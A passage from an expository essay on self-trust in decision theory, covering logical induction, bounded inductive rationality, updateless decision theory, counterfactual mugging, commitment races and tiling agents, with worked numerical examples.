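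Even a small error can matter when the agent considers an unlikely change of mind. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.002 to its later credence in a claim exceeding 0.95, and the self-trust inequality is off by 0.001. The left side may then be as low as 0.0009. Dividing by 0.002 gives a present credence in the claim of only 0.45, conditional on the later credence exceeding 0.95. The agent therefore takes longest to establish trust in its later self for the changes of mind it considers least likely.

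### Why thinking longer can look better

Good's proof carries over to logical inductors in the limit. Suppose an agent is choosing among a few options. Let $V(a)$ be its present estimate of what it gets by choosing option $a$ now, and let $L_a$ be its later self's estimate of $a$ if it defers.

1. As in Good's proof, $E[\max_a L_a] \ge \max_a E[L_a]$, where $E$ is the agent's present expectation.
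2. Assume that for every option, $V(a) \le E[L_a]$.
3. Then $E[\max_a L_a] \ge \max_a V(a)$, so the agent expects its later self's highest estimate to be at least as high as its best estimate today.
4. The payoff from deferring matches that highest estimate on average, by the theorem with weights. For each option, set the weight close to 1 when the later self picks it and close to 0 otherwise, then add up the equations.

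Without step 4, the later self's choice might be good only according to its own estimates. Suppose ten options are all worth 0.5, and the later self's estimate of each is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.4, independently of the others. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest is almost always 0.6, even though the chosen option is worth only 0.5. A logical inductor learns not to expect this kind of overestimate from its later self.

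The weights must vary continuously, so when two options are almost tied, the later self's choice has to shift gradually from one to the other, for example by randomizing. The later self loses little by doing this, since the two estimates are nearly equal. The number of options has to stay small because each one adds to the total error.

The critical premise is step 2, that choosing $a$ now is worth no more than the agent expects its later self to think $a$ is worth if it defers. When the payoff depends only on a digit of π, the premise holds approximately by the first theorem, because the ticket pays the same on either day. But the theorem compares two estimates of a single quantity, and "I accept today" and "I defer and then accept" may be different events with different payoffs. Logical induction does not guarantee that deferring and then accepting is as good as accepting today.

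In the first section's bet on the program, accepting now paid 10 or −10 and was worth 2. Suppose that after a delay the terms are 9 or −11. The agent expects its later self to value accepting at 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = 1 on average, so the premise fails by 1. Deferring may still be better, since with the check that is right 90% of the time it is worth 0.54 × 9 − 0.04 × 11 = 4.42, compared with 2 for accepting now.

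If the premise fails, the argument supports a weaker conclusion, but it doesn't follow that the agent should act now. If the later estimate of today's best option falls short by $s$ on average, deferring is at most about $s$ worse than choosing now. The shortfall can arise because other people respond differently to an early choice, or because the later self predictably undervalues the option.

### Trust from a track record

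A logical inductor assigns credences, but using them to make choices raises a further problem. Suppose a deterministic agent can take a sure payment of 1/2 or open a box. The box contains 1 if the agent's program takes the sure payment and 0 if it opens the box. If the agent is certain it will take the payment, the box looks better, and if it is certain it will open the box, the payment looks better. An agent that knows everything logic implies would know its own choice, so it can't always choose the better option here.

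Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the problem by judging choices only on the rewards they bring. The agent faces a long series of decisions. In each round it picks an option, estimates its reward, then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never has to work out what rewards the other options would have brought. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are rules that each recommend an option and promise a reward in every round.

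The theory sets two requirements. Over the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. And if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have evidence against it. To get this evidence, the agent tests the hypothesis by following its recommendation. If $M$ is the set of test rounds, $r_t$ the reward in round $t$ and $h_t$ the promise, the hypothesis has the record

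$$\sum_{t \in M} (r_t - h_t).$$

In the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis, this record has to fall without limit.

Neither requirement constrains the agent's choices much on its own. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, however badly it chooses. But it fails the second requirement if some hypothesis promises 0.6 and always delivers it, because that hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in every round and no test ever counts against it. To meet the second requirement, the agent has to raise its estimate to at least 0.6, and the first requirement means that it must also earn that much on average.

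Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has a budget, recommends an option and promises a reward. It bids the reward it promises, or its whole budget if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winning hypothesis pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much lose money and therefore control over the agent's choices.

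In this example, deciding now always yields 0.6, while leaving the choice to a program yields 1 if the program is right and 0 if it is wrong. Two hypotheses each start with a budget of 1. One recommends deciding now and promises 0.6, and the other recommends deferring and promises 0.9.

| Round | Bid for deciding now | Bid for deferring | The agent | Reward | Budget for deferring afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
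| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | defers | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | defers | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | decides now | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Two rounds are too few to judge the program, so the agent must be able to test it again. In the full construction, every hypothesis receives a small allowance each round. The allowances shrink over time, so their effect on the average disappears, but each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit. Once the second hypothesis has more than 0.6 to bid, the agent will defer again.

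If the program is right only half the time, each new test takes at least 0.6 from the hypothesis's budget and returns 0.5 on average. The budget keeps running out, so the agent decides for itself in almost every round.

If the program is right 80% of the time, a promise of 0.9 is still too high. But a third hypothesis that recommends deferring and promises 0.75 gains 0.05 per test on average. It soon accumulates enough to bid its full promise every time, so the agent's estimate rises to at least 0.75. Since deciding now yields only 0.6, the agent can earn an average of 0.75 only by deferring in at least three rounds out of four. A similar hypothesis that promises 0.79 raises the required share to 95%. The calculation assumes that the agent can't predict which of the program's answers will be right.

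The agent learns all this without following any of the program's reasoning. The hypothesis "defer, and expect 0.75" takes almost no computing, however hard the program's calculations are. The agent does need a little more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's next choice, recommend something else and promise 1, and the agent would never test that promise.

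Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that if one option in each round can easily be shown to yield at least some amount, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those amounts. The agent therefore averages at least 0.6 in the long run even when it can defer, although it earned only 0.5 per round in the first two rounds. In the problem with the box, the agent learns to take the sure payment because opening the box has yielded nothing whenever it tried.

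### What the two approaches guarantee

| | Logical induction | Bounded inductive rationality |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent learns | credences in mathematical statements | which recommendations to follow |
| What exposes an error | a trader could profit from it | rewards fall short of promises |
| Feedback required | proofs of theorems over time | a reward after each choice |
| Long-run guarantee | present estimates match expected later ones | average reward at least matches what an option reliably pays |
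| Guarantee for a single decision | none | none |

Logical induction suits an agent that wants to trust its later self on an unanswered question, if the question belongs to a series the agent can learn from. The guarantee covers only the later self's estimates, so the agent still needs the critical premise to conclude that waiting is worthwhile. Bounded inductive rationality does not need that premise because the reward for deferring already includes any harm the delay does in that round. If the offer disappears while the agent defers, the agent receives a lower reward, which worsens the track record of deferring.

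But building a track record is dangerous if one mistake can be ruinous. In this theory, every reward lies between 0 and 1, so the agent can lose at most 1 on a failed test, and it can always try again. Someone deciding whether to leave their life savings to a later self's judgment may get only one try. The agent also pursues the highest reward in the current round and ignores the effects on later rounds, so it could learn to favour a decider that does well now but leaves it worse options later.

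Oesterheld and colleagues don't expect any theory to remove these limits entirely. They argue that none could specify the best use of ten hours of computing on every problem, or the right odds to offer a colleague on an unproved conjecture. For a single important decision, the agent has to use the record of similar decisions and judge for itself how similar they are. The theorems support relying on such a record, but they don't establish how long it has to be.

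The two approaches may be more closely related than they seem. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that a logical inductor with added pseudo-randomness could be used to build an agent that meets their criterion. They leave open whether a stronger version of the criterion would also give the agent coherent credences like those a logical inductor develops.

### Treating later thoughts as observations

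In the bet on the program, a fixed plan was as good as deferring, because the agent could list both results of the check and choose a response to each. It can't easily do this for an hour of thought, because the later self will know all its new credences, and the agent would need a probability for every possible set of them. On any given day, a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all its later credences would be far longer than any of those statements.

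Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished proposal by Sam Eisenstat called Bayesian logical induction. It starts with a logical inductor whose prices already obey the basic rules of probability and adds rules for statements too large for the inductor to price. With these rules, the changes in the inductor's credences from one day to the next again count as Bayesian updates on something observed. The agent can then treat its later thoughts as signals and at least define a plan that responds to them.

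The proposal is at an early stage. To choose a plan, the agent would also have to estimate the consequences of each response it might make, and Demski and colleagues only conjecture which extra rules would make those estimates sensible. Until someone works out the details, an agent that wants to use thoughts it can't list in advance has to defer.

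## Checking whether waiting changes what others do

An agent may lose by deferring to a later self even if that self is better informed, reasons well and wants what the agent wants. Good's theorem and the critical premise in the argument from logical induction both require that an option is worth as much later as it is now. This condition can fail when other people respond to what the agent has chosen or to how it chooses.

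### A rival who sees only what you have done

Suppose the agent and a rival are each thinking of opening a shop in a small town. Demand is high with probability 0.6. A lone shop earns 10 if demand is high and loses 5 if it is low. If both open, each loses 5 whatever the demand. The agent will learn from a survey in two months whether demand is high.

If the agent opens now, the rival sees the shop and stays away, so the agent expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. Without a rival, it would be better to wait for the survey and open only if demand is high, which is worth 6. But the rival decides next month. If the agent waits, the rival finds no shop in the town and opens one, because it also expects 4 from having the town to itself. The agent's later self then knows the demand exactly but can't use that knowledge, because a second shop would lose 5, so waiting is worth 0.

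This rival notices commitments the agent has already made but can't predict what the later self will do, so an early choice influences it in a way that a later one can't. Waiting may still be right if the rival might not come. If the rival opens during the wait with probability $r$, deferring is worth $6(1-r)$, which is more than 4 when $r$ is below 1/3. The agent might also be able to keep the rival out without deciding, by buying an option to lease the only suitable site. It should pay up to 2 for that option.

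The value of deferring can change if the rival can foresee the later self's choice. If the later self will stay out whenever it finds another shop, the rival knows that opening is safe, and deferring is still worth 0. But if the later self will open whenever the survey shows high demand, even if the rival is already there, the rival would lose 5 by opening. It would have to share the town when demand is high and would have too few customers when demand is low, so it stays away and the agent gets 6.

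The difficulty is that a later self who did find a rival's shop would do better to stay out. Demski and colleagues give mutually assured destruction as an example of the same difficulty. A country deters an attack by promising to retaliate, but once the attack has happened, retaliating only adds to its losses. An agent that always picks the option that is best by its current beliefs cannot make that promise credible.

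### A predictor you can outthink

In Newcomb's problem, an open box contains 1 and a closed box contains either 10 or nothing. The agent can take only the closed box or both boxes. A predictor has already put 10 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

Agent Simulates Predictor is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The original post, *Agent Simulates Predictor*, is on LessWrong under the username cousin_it. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes it as a problem in which extra computing power seems to hurt the agent.

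1. The agent has time to run the predictor's entire calculation, so it can find out what is in the closed box before choosing.
2. Once it knows, taking both boxes is worth 1 more than taking the closed box alone, whether the closed box is full or empty. An agent that goes by its current beliefs therefore takes both.
3. The predictor lacks the time to run the agent's calculation, but it can reason about the agent in general terms. It can work out that anyone who first learns the contents and then picks the better option will take both boxes.
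4. The predictor leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets 1.

In versions of the problem based on formal proofs, the predictor computes more slowly than the agent but has stronger axioms to compensate. The predictor can then prove what the agent will do, even though the agent can simulate the predictor.

An agent that committed to the closed box before running the calculation would get 10. An agent that leaves the choice to a later self, which knows the contents and takes the better option, gets 9 less. The later self is better informed in Blackwell's sense, because it knows everything the agent knows and also the contents. Blackwell's theorem still holds, but it compares signals about a state that doesn't depend on who receives them. Here, the contents of the box depend on what the decider will do with its information.

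Demski and colleagues call a decision problem fair if it doesn't punish agents for the details of how they think. It would be fair to punish agents for walking east, since any agent can walk another way, but not for being written in C++. Agent Simulates Predictor is fair in this sense because the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take. An agent can simulate the predictor, learn what the boxes contain and still get 10, provided it reliably leaves the open box behind, so the predictor isn't just penalizing intelligence, as a critic might say.

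### Choosing a response by earlier beliefs

An agent that does this is updateless. It chooses its response to an observation by the expected value of that response under the beliefs it held before the observation. Wei Dai proposed the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Before the agent has simulated the predictor, the policy of taking only the closed box whatever the simulation shows is worth 10, and the policy of taking both is worth 1. The updateless agent therefore takes only the closed box, even after it knows what the box contains.

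Dai's original version chooses one response at a time. Let $p$ be the agent's earlier credences, $u$ its utility, and $\pi^*(o)$ the act it takes after observing $o$. Then

$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_a E_p\big[u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big],$$

which means that the agent picks the act $a$ with the highest expected utility, supposing that $a$ is how it responds to $o$. An ordinary Bayesian agent would also suppose that it has observed $o$. The updateless agent leaves that out, so its calculation includes what happens in the cases where it never observes $o$ at all.

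An agent that chooses each response separately can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, the agent presses a red or a green button, forgets the choice, then presses one again, knowing this is its second try. It gets \$10 if it presses green both times, \$5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability $q$ to the other press being green, pressing green is worth $10q$ and pressing red is worth $5(1-q)$. Red is worth more when $q$ is below 1/3, so an agent that expects itself to press red will do so both times.

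In 2010, Dai corrected this by choosing the whole policy at once:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi E_p\big[u \mid \pi^* = \pi\big].$$

The agent now compares all four combinations of presses and chooses green both times. But comparing every combination can take a lot of calculation. With two acts and ten yes-or-no observations, there are 1,024 possible sets of observations and $2^{1024}$ policies. Demski and colleagues think that powerful agents can't realistically choose every response in one big computation and will have to do some new thinking when a situation arises.

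### Paying for a coin that has already landed

The standard test case for updateless decision theory is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for \$10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent \$100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads.

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = \$45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, an updateless agent still pays, but an ordinary Bayesian agent refuses because, by its current beliefs, paying would only lose it \$10. An agent that leaves the decision to an ordinary Bayesian later self therefore gives up an expected \$45, even though that later self has learned a relevant fact and reasoned correctly.

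An updateless agent can still use evidence, as Demski and colleagues show by adding some to the coin example. Suppose the coin is biased, every bias is equally likely, and the predictor lets the agent watch ten demonstration flips before the one that counts. The best response depends on what the predictor does after tails, when it works out whether the agent would have paid.

The predictor might ask what the agent would have done after seeing the same demonstration flips. If the chance of heads is now $h$, paying costs \$10 with probability $h$ and earns \$100 with probability $1-h$, so the agent should pay when

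$$100(1-h) > 10h, \quad\text{that is, when } h < \tfrac{10}{11}.$$

If every bias is equally likely at the start, ten heads in ten flips raise the chance of another head to 11/12. This is just above the limit, so the agent should refuse.

Alternatively, the predictor might average over all the demonstrations the agent could have seen, and pay the \$100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall probability of paying. If a particular result of the demonstration had probability $w$ in advance, a policy of paying after that result raises the chance of the prize by $w$. The final flip lands tails half the time overall, so this is worth $50w$. The agent pays \$10 whenever that result comes up and heads follows, for an expected cost of $10wh$. Since $h$ is at most 1, this is less than $50w$, so the agent should always pay. The table gives the value of paying each time a result comes up.

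| Heads in ten demonstration flips | Chance of heads on the next flip | Value of paying if the predictor keeps the result fixed | Value of paying if the predictor averages over results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | \$45 | \$45 |
| 9 | 0.83 | \$8.33 | \$41.67 |
| 10 | 0.92 | −\$0.83 | \$40.83 |

The agent should use the evidence in its decision exactly when the predictor takes account of that evidence. Demski and colleagues suggest more generally that an updateless agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian after an observation as long as its response has almost no effect on how likely each possible observation was, or on what the agent gets after the other observations. Most everyday decisions meet both requirements. A patient who waits for a scan can act on the result, because nobody chose the treatments on offer by predicting how the patient would respond to a different result.

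*Doubts about Updatelessness* calculates the value of learning something that the predictor keeps fixed. In its example, the agent gains \$2 if a bit is 1, provided it would pay \$1 if the bit were 0. Before deciding whether to agree to pay, it can look at a second bit, which matches the first 75% of the time. Agreeing without looking is worth \$0.50. If the agent looks, it should agree only when the second bit is 1, which is worth 0.5 × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) = \$0.625.

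Good's theorem therefore survives in a modified form. Let $x$ be the information that the predictor keeps fixed, $\pi$ a policy for everything else, and $V(\pi, x)$ what the policy is worth given $x$. Then

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\max_\pi V(\pi,x) \;\ge\; \max_\pi \sum_x P(x)\,V(\pi,x).$$

The proof is the same as Good's, with policies in place of options. An agent should first learn everything it can that others will hold fixed when they predict it, then choose its policy. If the predictor also imagined the other bit coming out differently, this guarantee would no longer hold, and the agent should choose its policy before looking.

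### When the coin is a calculation

The predictor could replace the coin with a digit far along in π. The agent pays \$10 if the digit is even and gets \$100 if it is odd, but only if it would have paid had the digit been even. Before calculating the digit, the agent might give each case a credence of 0.5, so a policy of paying again looks to have an expected value of \$45. Updateless reasoning seems to apply here too, but three things make the case harder.

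A logical inductor's early credences can be arbitrary, whereas an agent's beliefs before a coin toss are reasonable and lack only one observation. One early state might give "even" a credence of 0.5, and another 0.95 for no good reason. At 0.95, paying seems to be worth −\$4.50, so the agent would refuse. If it keeps deciding by the credences it happened to start with, it can repeat that mistake long after it has learned more accurate ones.

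The early agent also has to hand control to a reasoner it doesn't understand. Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, points out that in simple models of updateless decision theory, the agent already knows everything that logic implies and learns only from observation. It is as powerful at the start as it will ever be, so it can write a complete table of responses for its later selves to follow without thinking. An agent that learns by calculating has later selves that are smarter than it is, so it has to choose a complicated program and let it run instead of writing a table.

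Garrabrant therefore regards this, too, as a problem of robust delegation, which means handing goals to a more capable successor. He argues that earlier and later selves can avoid any conflict only if a single centre of control governs them. It must be simple enough for the early agent to follow, and the later agent must use all its extra power on that centre's behalf. Nobody knows how to guarantee this, so an agent that chooses its policy early to avoid deferring ends up deferring anyway.

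Finally, it isn't clear what the predictor is supposed to imagine, because the digit, unlike the result of a coin flip, could not have been different. *Doubts about Updatelessness* considers a predictor that changes the steps in the agent's program that obviously compute the digit, then runs the altered program. Suppose two agents both know that the digit is odd. One computes it openly, so its altered version concludes that the digit is even and refuses to pay. The other computes it in an obscure way that the predictor overlooks, so its altered version still believes that the digit is odd. This version recognizes that the request to pay isn't happening in the real world and agrees, since agreeing there costs nothing. The predictor therefore rewards only the second agent.

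That problem is unfair by the standard of Demski and colleagues, because the reward depends on how the agents think. *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that such cases have more to do with influencing a predictor's calculation than with caring about mathematically impossible worlds.

### Letting early beliefs decide how to use later ones

A compromise is to fix the policy early but let it draw on later thinking. Abram Demski describes such a method in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses the resulting credences to choose a policy, which is a program that takes a set of credences and returns an act. Then the agent runs the inductor for much longer, gives the new credences to the chosen program, and performs the act it returns.

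In its early state, the agent can defer completely by choosing the program "take whichever option ranks highest under the later credences", and it will do so if it expects that to work best. It can also choose a program that uses the later credences for some purposes but not others.

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the method works if the early stage is short enough for the predictor to reproduce, because the predictor can then work out which program the agent will choose. At that stage the agent doesn't yet know what is in the closed box, so it can recognize that the box will be full if it chooses a program that leaves the open box behind. If the agent takes only the closed box with probability $s$ and the predictor puts $10s$ in it, the agent gets $10s + (1-s) = 1 + 9s$ on average, so it does best to leave the open box every time. If the predictor instead fills the closed box whenever $s$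 is at least 0.95, the agent can take both boxes one time in twenty and average 10.05.

In counterfactual mugging with a digit of π, the agent learns to pay as long as the digit is too hard for the early stage to compute. In another of Demski's examples, an agent's creator examined its code and decided to run it only if it would predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but never having existed would be worse. The early stage should choose to plant them, but only if it makes the choice before it can infer that it exists, because an agent that knows it is already running gains nothing by planting them.

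The method therefore depends on how early the agent chooses its policy. If it chooses too late, it already knows the fact it needed to ignore, and if it chooses too early, it relies on credences that are close to arbitrary. An earlier choice handles more problems in the long run, but the agent takes longer to reach sensible policies. Demski offers no rule for finding the right moment, and calls the method a dirty trick that gives little insight into why it works. The agent is also locked into the chosen policy, unless that policy includes some way to revise it.

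The method fails on some problems wherever the early stage falls. In Troll Bridge, an agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if and only if the agent crosses as a random experiment. The agent can cross safely if it does so because crossing looks best. But if the agent had a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only as an experiment, and the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof of the claim would therefore make the claim true, so by Löb's theorem the claim is provable. Once the agent finds this argument, it refuses to cross except in experiments, which always end in an explosion and seem to confirm its belief. Demski is fairly sure that policy selection fails here, although he had not checked the proof in detail. Shortening the early stage only postpones the failure, because the stage has to grow over time and will eventually be long enough for the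 agent to find the argument.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* proposes a principle called Eventual Learning, under which the agent always chooses its policy by beliefs it held at some earlier time, and that earlier time moves forward without limit. An agent that lags a year behind would pay for a coin tossed last month, because it didn't know the result a year ago, but it would refuse to pay for one tossed a decade ago. The principle is meant to ensure that the agent eventually acts on what it learns. A fully updateless agent might forever give weight to strange possibilities in its original beliefs, such as what the essay calls "lizard worlds", in which lizards reward agents for updating on what they see. An ordinary Bayesian can disregard such worlds once it learns that it doesn't live in one.

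### Which past self to heed

Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher, suggests choosing the past self according to the kind of effect in question, rather than using the same lag for every decision. The agent should listen to the most recent version of itself that could still have made a useful commitment, had some idea of what the commitment would achieve, and hadn't yet seen how things turned out.

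- For the ordinary consequences of an act, that is the present self.
- For effects on something another agent did earlier because it predicted the act, it is the past self that was still waiting for the other agent to move.
- For effects on what would have happened if events had gone another way, it is the last self that didn't know which way they would go.

Diffractor reaches this rule by eliminating the alternatives. A future self's beliefs aren't available yet. A more recent past self would consider the matter settled and see no reason to pay. A more distant past self would prefer to leave the commitment to a later self that knows more and can still make it. There may also be no fact about what the agent would have believed if the digits of π had been different.

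Counterfactual mugging with evidence is a good test of the rule, and the rule gives the right answer in both versions. If the predictor keeps the demonstration flips fixed, the last self that didn't know the outcome is the one that had seen the flips but not the final toss. After ten heads, that self would refuse to pay. If the predictor averages over the possible demonstrations, the agent has to go back to the self that had seen no flips, and that self would pay.

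Diffractor doesn't treat these earlier preferences as absolute. If an agent made a commitment when it expected a life to be at stake, it needn't keep that commitment when it finds the whole world at stake. The agent weighs its past self's reasons against the direct consequences it now sees, so if predictors rarely matter, it will usually act on its present beliefs. The rule is still tentative, and it only helps an agent that knows what the others are predicting and which facts they hold fixed.

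### Does learning weaken the agent's position?

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning about logic, argues that no theory will remove this difficulty completely, because it reflects an unavoidable trade-off. An agent that lets its acts depend more on what it learns can respond better to its situation, but others can also steer it more by choosing what it learns. Soto was answering the suggestion that superintelligent AI systems would avoid conflict with each other simply by being updateless.

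He also rejects the natural remedy of learning everything and then deciding which information to use. Others can influence the procedure for deciding if it depends on the information, and otherwise the agent has fixed its policy in advance, including any mistakes in its early beliefs. Thinking can cause the same trouble as observing, because even a rough guess about an opponent's strategy is information that might lead the agent to give way. Each side may therefore want to commit before thinking about the other, a problem known as a commitment race.

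Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information. It responds to each discovery as its past self would have wanted, so knowing more can't make it act against its earlier interests. The exception is when another agent punishes it specifically for having learned something, and Yudkowsky thinks doing so should leave the punisher worse off. *Towards a New Decision Theory* supports the idea that updateless agents learn with an example in which balls are drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls. An agent has to state the probability that each ball will be red, and is scored on its accuracy. The best policy is to say 1/2 for the first ball and 4/9 for the second if the first was red, as a Bayesian would.

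We can test both views on the two shops. Suppose again that the rival can usually foresee how the agent's later self will choose. The agent's policy is to wait for the survey and open if demand is high, whatever the rival has done. If the rival foresees this, it stays away, and the policy is worth 6, compared with 4 for opening at once. The agent learns both the level of demand and whether the rival has opened, but bases its choice only on demand. As Yudkowsky says, it never has to avoid finding anything out, and it does better than an agent that commits to opening before the survey.

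But the policy depends on a guess about the rival. Let $r$ be the probability that the rival has already committed itself to opening without considering what the agent will do. In that case, the agent still opens when demand is high and loses 5, for an average of −3. The policy is therefore worth

$$6(1-r) - 3r = 6 - 9r.$$

At $r = 0.2$, this is 4.2. If the rival reasons the same way and adopts the same policy, both shops open whenever demand is high, and each averages −3 instead of the 4.2 it expected. Both read the survey and did the calculation correctly, but each began with a mistaken belief about the other and had decided in advance not to let its choice depend on the fact that would have corrected it.

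The agent could instead find out whether the rival has committed and stay out if it has. This policy is worth $6(1-r')$, where $r'$ is the probability that the rival commits when it can foresee that the agent will yield. With $r = 0.2$, it is better than the unyielding policy as long as $r'$ is below 0.3. The agent should hold firm if its willingness to yield would tempt many more rivals to move first, and yield if few rivals would notice. Yudkowsky is right that the agent loses nothing by knowing the rival's move, but Soto is right that whether to act on that knowledge depends on the agent's beliefs about the rival. Soto also thinks that many practical measures could reduce the problem, since agents may find that most kinds of learning are safe.

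Updateless decision theory doesn't explain how two agents with different starting beliefs could reach compatible policies. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes early hopes that it would, because an updateless agent can choose a policy that gives others a reason to cooperate, or can treat its own cooperation as evidence that similar agents will cooperate too. The essay concludes that these hopes have not worked out, and connects the failure to the theory's difficulties with logical uncertainty. An agent facing a capable rival therefore has to estimate numbers like $r$ and $r'$ from how such rivals have behaved before. If the two can talk before either commits, they may do better to agree on who gets the town, since a coin toss would be worth 3 to each if the winner waits for the survey.

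## Whether to restrict the later self in advance

An agent can sometimes restrict its later choices in advance. A saver can open an account that blocks withdrawals until retirement, and a program that can edit its own code can fix how it will respond to a future input. The last section showed that such restrictions can benefit the agent when others respond to how it will choose. But they also stop the later self from using what it learns, so an agent that fixed every later choice would lose the benefit of waiting.

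Demski and colleagues ask when an agent would see no advantage in changing its later self. In their terms, an earlier self trusts a later one if, given the chance to modify it, the earlier self would not prefer to. A decision procedure "tiles" if the earlier selves of an agent using it always trust the later ones. The term refers to how a pattern of tiles repeats across a plane.

This kind of trust shows only that the agent sees nothing to gain by changing its later self, not that the later self is right. If a way of deciding doesn't tile, an agent that follows it will want to replace it. For example, causal decision theory recommends acts by what they cause, so it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An agent that follows the theory and hears about the problem in advance would want to turn itself into one that takes only the closed box.

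### Agents that act only on proofs

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied tiling for agents that act only if they can prove the action meets some criterion. Because of Löb's theorem, such an agent cannot prove that all the conclusions of a successor with the same axioms will be true. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle.

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) illustrates the obstacle with a puzzle. Someone either offers a program chocolate or shows it another program's source code and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. The designer wants the program to take the chocolate and to accept a wide range of successors, but every later program in the chain of successors must take the chocolate too. A program counts as good if every program in every such chain that starts with it takes the chocolate.

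An obvious design is to accept a successor exactly when there is a proof that the successor is good. A program with this design can't accept an exact copy of itself, even though the program is good if the proofs are reliable.

1. To accept the copy, the program must prove that the copy is good, so it must prove that every successor the copy would accept is good.
2. The copy accepts a successor whenever there is a proof that the successor is good. The program therefore has to prove, for every possible successor, "if there is a proof that it is good, then it is good".
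3. One possible successor refuses chocolate, so the statement that it is good is false.
4. By Löb's theorem, the program's system would then also prove that this successor is good.

A program whose system proves only true statements therefore has to reject a copy of itself. It could approve a successor that uses weaker axioms, but then each generation would need weaker axioms than the last.

Payor avoids the problem by changing the definition of "good". A program is now good if it takes the chocolate and accepts a successor only when there is a proof that the successor is good in this same sense. The revised program accepts a successor when it has such a proof. To accept its copy, it has to prove that the copy accepts a successor only when a proof exists, which is true by design, but it doesn't have to prove that the proofs are correct.

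Concluding that every later program will take the chocolate still requires trusting the proofs. The revised program accepts the original design and every successor the original would have accepted. But it rejects a program that searches for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, because the extra layer brings the problem back. Payor calls the solution brittle and notes that another writer proposed the idea 13 years earlier.

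*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes another program that can accept its copy. The program accepts a successor if it can prove that the successor takes the chocolate and would accept only programs that the original would accept. Its copy passes because the two accept exactly the same programs. But the program must reject any successor that has learned to recognize more good programs than it can, so later generations may become stricter but never more permissive.

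A reader of Payor's post asked whether a high probability could replace a proof. For that to work, the chance of failure would have to shrink quickly from one generation to the next. If the first successor has a 1% chance of refusing the chocolate and the chance halves with each generation, there is about a 98% chance that none refuses. If the chance stays at 1%, a chain has a 37% chance of lasting 100 generations. Payor agreed that a realistic chain of trust may need probabilities, but asked what reason the agent would have for trusting those probabilities.

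### When a restriction gains nothing

Demski and colleagues use probabilities instead of proofs, and their agent is updateless. They prove three tiling theorems, which they describe as sketches.

The simplest argument against restriction covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at once in a fair world, meaning one where its payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. For every policy that includes a restriction, another policy without it produces the same behaviour and so the same payoff, which means the restriction can't help. This is a weak form of trust, because the agent has already chosen all its responses and left its later self nothing to decide.

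Another theorem covers an agent that chooses one response at a time. It assumes that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each response in that policy also looks at least as good as the agent's own response. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent trusts itself only by assuming that its decisions are good. In Theorem 3, they try to show how the agent could reach that conclusion by reasoning about how it decides.

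For example, a manager orders a large or small amount of stock on Monday, and on Friday chooses whether to have it delivered by road or rail.

| | Road on Friday | Rail on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Large order on Monday | 4 | 10 |
| Small order on Monday | 6 | 7 |

On Monday, she could also sign a contract that fixes the method of delivery. Under the theorem's five assumptions, no contract is better than her best order without one.

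| Assumption | What it requires | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A restriction fixes one response to one other observation and can't force a further restriction. | The contract fixes Friday's delivery and nothing else. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | A restriction is worth the same as identical behaviour without it. | A large order with a rail contract is worth 10, the same as a large order followed by rail. |
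| Faith in Joint Argmax | If the agent supposes only that its later choice will be the one from the best pair, it expects at least what that pair is worth. | She expects at least 10 from "the delivery in the best pair", even before she knows which one it is. |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the later choice that looks best by itself is also the one from the best pair. | Rail is better for either order, and it is in the best pair. |
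| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose the response with the highest expected utility. | She is certain that she will compare the two deliveries and pick the better one. |

The proof starts with any restriction, such as a large order with a contract for road, and replaces it in steps that never lower its value.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this contract is worth 4, the same as a large order followed by road.
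2. Keep road fixed and choose the best order to go with it. A small order raises the value to 6.
3. Choose the best delivery as well. The best pair is a large order and rail, which is worth 10.
4. Replace "rail" with the description "whichever delivery is in the best pair". By Faith in Joint Argmax, the manager still expects at least 10.
5. Replace that description with "whichever delivery looks best by itself". By Action Coordination, she is certain that the two descriptions pick out the same delivery.
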